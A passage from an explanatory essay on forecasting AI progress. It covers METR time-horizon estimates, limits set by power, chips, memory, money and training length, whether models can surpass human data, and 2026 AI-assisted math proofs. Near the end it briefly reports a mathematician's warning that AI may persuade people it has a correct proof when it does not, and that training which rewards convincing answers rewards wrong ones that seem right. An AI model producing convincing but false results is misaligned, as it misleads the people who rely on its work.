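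In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval was very wide, but of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

Her first forecast may turn out better than she feared. In November METR reportedly found that recent models could finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is the upper edge of her original range. A good forecaster should see results beyond that edge one time in five. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December, which would make her revised guess worse than her original one. The comparison is rough, because her guess concerned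 METR's older tasks, which it has since changed. Even so, it is a reason not to revise a forecast too much after one surprise.

### Keeping a fair tally

Most lists of failed predictions come from people with a case to make. Brooks presents his 20 executives as a reminder of how strong the hype was, and Astral Codex Ten collects premature predictions of a plateau for the opposite purpose. If optimists and sceptics each make 50 forecasts and are right 40% of the time, each side can publish an accurate list of 30 failures by the other. Even if the optimists were right 80% of the time, the sceptics could still list ten of their failures.

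Selective memory and financial motives further distort the sample. Once a forecast comes true, it soon seems obvious, which may be why people repeat Brin's five-year forecast more often than his ten-year one. Executives want investors to believe that a breakthrough is near. Obsolete points out that Sutskever also had a motive, since his new company had much less money than its rivals and stood to gain if scale no longer determined which company led.

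A fair tally would score every forecast that was written down in advance with a date and a measure, and no others. Brooks and Cotra come closer to this than most. Brooks's list suggests that machines in the physical world arrive later than their makers say, and often later than a pessimist expects. Cotra's suggests the opposite error on software tasks with clear answers, where even forecasters who expect fast progress can underestimate it. This evidence comes from only two people, and neither list is long.

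AI research belongs partly to each kind. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate it by the end of 2026. Her software forecast had just gone wrong when she revisited the question in February, but she kept the 10% figure because research also takes judgement and creativity that the models lacked.

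## Limits of power, chips, money and physics

To apply the practical-limits test, a forecaster names something AI progress needs, estimates how much of it will be available, and works out when the trend in its use will reach that amount. The date is of little use if developers can switch to a substitute.

### Calculating the time to a limit

If an input is now at level L and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a ceiling K after

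years remaining = ln(K / L) / ln(g)

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, estimated that runs of up to about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030.

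The ceiling is 400 times the July 2025 level. Growing fourfold a year, it would take ln(400) / ln(4), or 4.3 years, to reach the ceiling, which is late 2029. Growing fivefold a year, it would take 3.7 years, which is spring 2029.

A large error in the estimated ceiling hardly changes this date. If the true ceiling is ten times higher, an input that grows fourfold each year reaches it only 1.7 years later (ln(10) / ln(4)). For an input that grows 20% a year, the same error would shift the date by almost 13 years.

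The table applies the formula to the ranges in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, excluding the supply of training text. It assumes fourfold growth from Grok 4.

| Constraint | Largest run possible in 2030 (operations) | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Late 2027 to early 2030 |
| Power from linked sites across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Early 2028 to mid-2031 |
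| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Spring 2029 to early 2032 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Late 2031 to spring 2034 |

The last row is there because training steps must run one after another, and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. All the ceilings are estimates for 2030. Less will be available before then and probably more afterwards, so ceilings the table dates before 2030 would be reached somewhat sooner than shown, and those it dates after 2030 probably somewhat later.

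When the ceiling rises by a factor c each year, g/c replaces g in the formula, and the date of reaching the ceiling becomes much less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose their share was 20%, their compute quadruples every year and the world's triples. They would need all of the world's compute after ln(5) / ln(4/3), or 5.6 years, in mid-2031. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, they would need all of it after 3.4 years, in spring 2029.

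### Electrical power

In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts (MW) at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). It expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four and less precise arithmetic to halve it again. The run would also last three times as long, which would cut the power to a third.

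Those savings postpone the limit by years. Epoch AI thought the largest single campus feasible by 2030 would use about 5 GW. Power use would grow from 27 MW to 5 GW in 3.8 years if it rose fourfold a year, as compute does, but in 7.5 years if it only doubled each year.

The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so a company would probably have to train such a model across several linked sites.

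Total US power supply is a more distant limit. On the present trend, US AI data centres could draw 100 GW by 2030, close to the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. If demand kept doubling, it would pass 477 GW, the average output of all US power stations in 2023, a little over two years later. The doubling therefore has to end in the early 2030s unless the US expands its power supply enormously.

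Ostrovsky thinks electricity supply will probably keep up with demand before 2030, because electricity costs little compared with chips. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford gas turbines too, and xAI used them to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. Data centres could also use spare grid capacity. If they partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the grid could supply them with another 76 GW. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

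Construction plans suggest that sites won't stop growth before 2028, though they may slow it a little. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the largest site in January 2028 would have the capacity of about 5.2 million H100s. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have the capacity of 3.7 million, three or four months behind the trend.

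Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect a larger delay later. A cluster of 100,000 chips typically takes one or two years to build, but a site that needs more than a gigawatt can take several. In that analysis, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but the newer data indicate that it will set the record about two years sooner. Longer building times may still slow growth, but Epoch AI overestimated them in this case.

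### Chips and memory

Chip production already limits growth, although the scarce component keeps changing. An AI chip combines processors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processors data quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that the main shortage in late 2024 was in packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, and that by 2025 it had moved to HBM. The four leading US designers of AI chips used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Their spending on components rose by about $30 billion that year, about $20 billion of it for HBM.

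Forecasters disagree about when the memory shortage will end. *Your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the market researcher IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028. The memory maker Samsung told investors in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026). Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year contracts, so it benefits if customers expect scarcity. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the chip market could fall in 2029, according to Chiang's *Sigmaintell* (2026).

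AI companies have obtained more memory partly by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but they can't do this for long. IDC says supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of all memory capacity, so if AI's needs doubled in a year and output stayed the same, nothing would be left for anyone else. There is more room to expand in advanced processors, where the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge output in 2024 and 2025. They could double their use every year for just over three years before taking all of that output.

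The shortages have slowed growth in compute without stopping it. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips.

Even at the slower rate, the world would probably make enough chips for the 2030 training run. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them in that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 800 million by the end of 2029. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 estimate that one training run could use 100 million, about an eighth of that total. If sales grew only 1.5-fold a year, 100 million would be more than half of the world's AI chips, and no single developer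 would be likely to get them.

### Money

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* tracks investment by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Their investment rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth until 2030.

If that forecast is right, flat spending will slow the growth of compute before 2030. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same spending would still buy about 30% more new capacity every year. But new capacity would take more than two and a half years to double, instead of the present nine months. The flat line, however, looks much like the IEA's old projections for solar power, which were far too low, so it is weak evidence about when spending will level off.

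On trends that Epoch AI fitted to company accounts up to early 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in about the third quarter of 2026. Their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash about 23%. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five remain profitable and can borrow, but once spending exceeds operating cash, its growth starts to depend on lenders and shareholders.

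So far lenders have been willing to finance AI data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. The debt includes $34.5 billion for chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but the arrangement depends on Broadcom and on Google, which backs the data centres, and neither can guarantee unlimited debt.

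The Information argues the opposite, that capital is now a tighter bottleneck than chips. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030. Meeting that demand could cost nearly $7 trillion. The consensus forecast is that the hyperscalers will spend about $4.6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, so other companies would have to provide much of the rest.

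Leading developers have been able to grow faster than total investment because others hold much of the world's AI compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI calculates that once leading developers use most of the total, investment would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing fourfold, even as chips get cheaper. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

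### The length of a training run

Developers can also use more compute by training for longer. The duration of notable runs has grown about 20% a year since 2010, and outsiders think GPT-4 took around 100 days to train in 2022. Starting from GPT-4 and growing at that rate, training runs would last a year after about seven years, in 2029. Starting from the 72 days that Meta spent training Llama 3.1 in 2024, they would reach a year in 2033.

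Epoch AI considers training runs of more than a year unlikely because the methods would be out of date by the end. Suppose a company must finish training by a fixed date and can't change its methods once training starts. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of x years achieves x · 3^(−x) times as much as a one-year run using the methods available at the deadline. This is greatest at x = 1/ln(3) years, or about 11 months. If methods improve 1.9-fold a year, the figure Patel and Han measured, the best length is about 19 months.

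Training runs will probably stop getting longer around 2030, but this will slow the growth of training compute only slightly. If compute grows fourfold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.2, growth without that factor will be 3.3-fold a year.

### The argument about 2030

These limits underlie a common forecast that growth in the inputs must slow around 2030, so AI will either reach very high capability by then or improve much more slowly afterwards. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. If AI has not passed the crucial thresholds before growth slows, passing them could take decades.

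The forecast is most convincing on spending, which can't keep doubling for long in an economy that grows a few per cent a year. It is less convincing in allowing only two outcomes. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop in 2029, because flat investment can keep adding to the stock of chips for years and researchers can still find better methods with the compute they have. Progress would slow but continue, as it would if the number of researchers stopped growing.

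In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated the chance that developers will have used enough compute by 2030 to discover learning algorithms as good as the brain's. His upper bound for the compute needed was 10^45 operations, a thermodynamic limit on the useful computation in all of evolution. He estimated that developers had already used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and treated each tenfold step from there to the upper bound as equally likely to contain the amount needed. He expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 to 19 steps. This gives a chance of up to about 20%, which he halved to allow for errors in the model.

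Under Erdil's assumption, the chance of success each year is proportional to the number of tenfold steps covered. Fourfold growth covers 0.6 of a step a year and 30% growth covers only 0.11, so slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly chance by about four fifths. This supports the claim that the years before a slowdown matter most. But at least 80% of the probability would still lie beyond 2030, so a failure to reach human-level AI by then would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence about whether it was possible. Erdil thinks the chance by 2030 is significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for worse algorithms by spending more on training.

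### Ways round a limit

When an input runs short, companies use less of it or replace it. For example, better chips have kept power use from growing as fast as compute, and developers have turned to gas turbines when they couldn't get a grid connection.

Efficiency can improve a lot within a year. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from getting more agent work out of each unit of compute. If no new chips had been made, capacity could still have grown by roughly 80%, provided the efficiency gains didn't depend on them.

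The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling even faster, but this improves the best models only if developers spend the savings on larger training runs or more experiments. They have done so thus far, which is why AI's total power use is rising, as Ostrovsky finds, even as each task gets cheaper.

A limit is most serious when nothing can replace the input and efficiency improves slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) nearly meets both conditions for the next year or two, because every leading chip needs it and new factories take years to build. Electricity is not close to being such a limit, at least until AI needs a large share of a country's supply.

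### Physical limits and the brain

The limits set by physics are remote. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^−13 joules each, more than 100 million times that minimum. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, energy efficiency could still improve 100,000-fold. That would take more than 45 years at 28% a year, the rate at which chips' energy efficiency improved between 2010 and 2024. Silicon chips will probably reach their own limits much sooner, but those limits would apply only to silicon.

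The human brain is better evidence that general intelligence needs little power. A whole person runs on about 100 watts, while Meta needed 27 million watts for Llama 3.1 (If Anyone Builds It, *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*). Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. Over 30 years this adds up to about 10^24 operations, and training Grok 4 took 500 times as many.

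On these estimates, developers already have enough hardware for human-level intelligence but lack the right algorithms. *If Anyone Builds It* infers that a shortage of power or data would delay AI only until someone invents a more efficient method. That is probably true, but the delay could be long. Engineers in 1800 knew from birds that heavy objects could fly, but they still needed another century to build a powered airplane. The brain shows that physics does not limit intelligence to a low level, but it does not show how soon progress with present methods will stall.

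### Limits and decisions

AI progress can also flatten because people decide to slow it down. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in every major input is feasible until 2030. It lists the most credible reasons for a slowdown as tight regulation, a change in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips and energy.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that starts everything six weeks late has about 15% less of it on any given date, but its compute grows just as fast. A legal cap on the size of training runs would stop that growth once runs reached it. If governments had set a cap of 10^27 operations when Grok 4 came out, the trend would have reached it in six months, even with no shortage of chips, power or money.

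A sigmoid fitted to such a curve would show a ceiling that a forecaster could easily mistake for a technical one. The price of compute would help identify the cause. When supply is the limit, developers bid against each other and prices rise, as in 2026, when the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. If regulators or investors had stopped the growth, chips would stand idle and the price would fall.

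## Whether models can exceed their training data

One proposed limit would remain even if power, chips and money were unlimited. Language models learn from human writing, so perhaps they can't become much better than the people who wrote it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models learn to imitate human text.
2. An imitator cannot surpass its source.
3. AI progress will therefore flatten near human level.

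Unlike a shortage of chips, this limit would put the ceiling at a particular height.

### The strongest version

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued for such a ceiling in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in November 2023. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. To go further, she would have to make discoveries herself, which is much slower than reading about them. Lee suspects that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

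Chess programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion. Lee attributes this to chess's simple, fixed rules, which let a program always look further ahead with more computing power. Most important work isn't like that. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament, and Lee thinks AI would also need slow trial and error in the physical world, with a lot of human help.

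Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, so his argument is mainly about how quickly that could happen. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* sets a firmer limit, at the level of a very intelligent person who keeps all human knowledge in their head. Even this limit is above the ability of any real person.

### The supply of human text

This argument differs from the claim that developers are running out of text, though people often confuse the two. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimates of when text will run out. Its 2024 revision projects that the largest training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The date would be slightly earlier if developers keep training models on more text than is optimal for their size, which makes the models cheaper to run.

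The first version of the estimate put the limit at around 2026, with about 9 trillion words of high-quality text available. Lee pointed to a later finding that models can train on the same text up to four times with little loss. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers enlarge models and training sets at the same rate, training sets double in size each year. Using all the text four times would then postpone the limit by two years.

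Developers can also choose better text. In the experiments described earlier, Patel and Han found that improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of text has not yet stopped progress there.

The claim that training text is running out is separate from the claim that models can't exceed human level. A model that learned from experiments could still pass human level even if the text ran out tomorrow, and Lee's student would be no closer to a discovery if people wrote ten times as much about what they already know.

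### Predicting more than the author knew

The second premise assumes that predicting a text takes no more ability than writing it. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives a counterexample from astronomy. In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws that govern its motion. He only had to write down what he saw, but a model predicting his next entry would do better if it worked out how planets move.

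In a simpler example, an author picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the primes. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it must factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying.

These examples show that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human ability, but not that training will produce that improvement. A model can reduce its loss much more by learning common patterns than by discovering a law that helps with a few rare lines of text. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

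### Averaging out mistakes

A model that imitates people can also outperform them by combining their answers. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority answer will be correct about 98% of the time.

A language model can take a similar vote when it chooses its output. The trained model assigns each possible next move or word a probability p. A setting called temperature, τ, then changes each probability to p^(1/τ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option as often as its sources did, while near zero it almost always picks the most common one.

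Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position. In the middle column of the table, the other 60% are split evenly among six mistakes. In the last column, 50% make the same mistake and 10% make another.

| Temperature | Model plays the best move, if mistakes differ | Model plays the best move, if half the players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
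| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | Almost always | Almost never |

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on real chess games. They trained models to predict the next move, using only online games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and the result of each game, but not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on the 1000 and 1300 groups both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on the 1500 group played no better than the players in its data.

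The method works only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found the least variety in the 1500 group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. Most of the gain came from a few positions, probably ones where a single blunder can decide the game.

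Averaging therefore shows that the second premise is not true in general, but it stops helping once the remaining mistakes are ones that most experts share, because a vote preserves them. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

A model can go further by combining different people's knowledge. A chemist and a statistician may each have half of an idea that neither could complete alone, and a model trained on both fields has both halves. The ceiling in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* already allows for this.

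### Learning from checked answers

The first premise, that models learn by imitating human text, was once roughly true but no longer describes how developers train leading models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries many answers to a problem, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The check might compare the model's final answer with a known one or run its code against tests. People may write the problems and the checks, but the model doesn't have to copy a human solution.

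Games provide the clearest precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games and beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program could generate as much reliable training data as its computing time allowed.

Language models start from a harder position, because a model that never finds a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts give it about a 0.1% chance of getting any reward. So what the model learned from human text still affects what it can learn next.

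In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is very strong. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

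Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in one test, and in 24 of 25 cases at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and can make it lose some solutions.

A hypothetical example shows how both measurements can be right. The original model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. The trained model has a 70% chance per attempt on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

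| | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 56% | 80% |

In the last column, the trained model does worse than the original. But suppose a task consists of ten problems in a row, each of a kind the trained model can solve, and the work is checked only at the end. The trained model completes the task about 3% of the time, while the original would need about 10^17 attempts for one success. Even if training only brings out abilities the model already had, it can make long tasks feasible that were practically impossible before.

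Later work disputes the finding itself. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it beat the original model even when both had many attempts, and solved some problems the original never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes Yue and colleagues' finding. A curriculum starts with easier problems, which can give a model its first rewards and prepare it for problems it would otherwise never solve.

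Yue and colleagues claim only that the training methods of the time were limited by the ability of the original model. This limit need not be near human level, and it rises if pretraining keeps improving the original model. They suggest larger-scale training and longer interaction with an environment as ways to exceed that limit.

### Training on model-generated text

When human text runs short, developers can train models on text that other models generated. Whether this helps depends on what developers do with the text before training.

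In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation learns from the unfiltered output of the last. Rare content disappears first, and the text eventually turns into nonsense. For example, suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact, in which case later models cannot recover it.

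The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if researchers added generated text to the human text instead of replacing it.

Generated text can also teach a model something new. Yue and colleagues found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning through distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's answers. Distillation can't make the strongest model more capable, but checking a model's attempts and training it on the successful ones can. DeepSeek trained r1 this way.

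The quality of the check matters most on hard problems. The table shows the share of correct answers in the resulting training data, assuming the check accepts every correct answer.

| Model's success rate | With a perfect check | With a check that also accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% |

A check that accepts one in ten wrong answers is good enough for problems the model usually solves, but on problems it rarely solves, most of the answers that pass the check and become training data are wrong.

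### The unit distance conjecture

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which he posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable square grid give a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

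An OpenAI general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, found the proof without human help. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof used existing mathematical tools, though apparently no one had applied them to this problem before. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

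In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. According to Thomas Bloom, people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to extend his construction to other number systems, and know a specialised part of number theory. If one mathematician in 20 met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 160,000 would meet all four.

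Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group of experts like them could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. In her view, the model succeeded by bringing together knowledge that people already had. A majority vote among experts would have failed, because most of them thought Erdős was right.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later arrived at the same central idea without internet access. That suggests the ability isn't unique to OpenAI's model, though the solution could still have been in the system's training data.

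Timothy Gowers considers whether AI might be good only at proofs of this kind. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Each missing yes-or-no hint doubles the number of possibilities to search, so 10 missing hints leave about a thousand and 40 leave about a trillion. He suspects that the unit distance counterexample needed fairly few hints. If AI could never do without more than a certain number of hints, that would be a real limit, but Gowers bets that AI mathematics is not about to plateau.

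### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

Events over the next six months supported his view. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if it has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Baez (2026) gives the counterexample:

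F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet F maps (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result. A reader can confirm this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao explains in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a nonzero determinant means a map can be undone close to any given point. The counterexample shows that it may still be impossible to undo the map as a whole.

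On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to n can differ from a simple estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the right statement, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. They certified it the next day.

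Alpöge contributed a great deal himself. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI produced most of the 377 mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each.

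Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

### What the mathematics refutes

The unit distance result refutes the claim that AI trained on human text cannot solve a problem that the best human experts could not. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence against that claim because Alpöge guided the work, but it shows that a mathematician can use AI to prove something that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove without it.

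None of these results tests whether imitation alone would be enough, because leading developers also use reinforcement learning, so the models had learned from more than human text. The results also don't refute the higher ceiling of a person who knows everything people know. Wood's account of the unit distance proof fits that ceiling well, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

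Lee's position also partly holds. He never expected AI to level off at chess, and mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules that a computer can apply. But he exempted chess because a program can work out the consequences of its moves, whereas no program could have searched every possible proof. AI solved these problems by combining knowledge with search, so the line between tasks that need knowledge and tasks that need computing power is less sharp than he suggested.

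### Work without a reliable check

A weaker version of the argument, that AI may progress more slowly where nobody can reliably check its answers, remains plausible. Acemoglu's argument already took this form, since it was about missing information on the desired outcome, which a proof checker supplies.

Checks make a difference even within mathematics. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Training that rewards answers for convincing people would also reward wrong answers that seem correct.

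Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His prediction allows for slower progress on other tasks, and METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement supports that possibility.

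In some fields a reliable check exists but takes a long time. Suppose a discovery takes 1,000 rounds of trial and feedback, each depending on the one before. The work takes about 17 hours if a computer can check each attempt in a minute, but about 19 years if each attempt needs a week in a laboratory. AI could shorten this by choosing better experiments or running several at once, but it would still have to wait for the results. Slow checks therefore slow AI progress in these fields without capping it at human level.

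Even when human opinion is the only check on its answers, AI can improve beyond what people can produce, because people can often recognise a better essay or plan than they could write. Progress from this feedback would slow once judges could no longer tell which of two answers was better, which may happen well above their own ability in some fields and close to it in others.

Skills that models learn on checkable problems may also carry over to problems that can't be reliably checked. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, none of which a proof checker can score. If he is right, work that can't be reliably checked will lag behind mathematics and programming for a while and then catch up.
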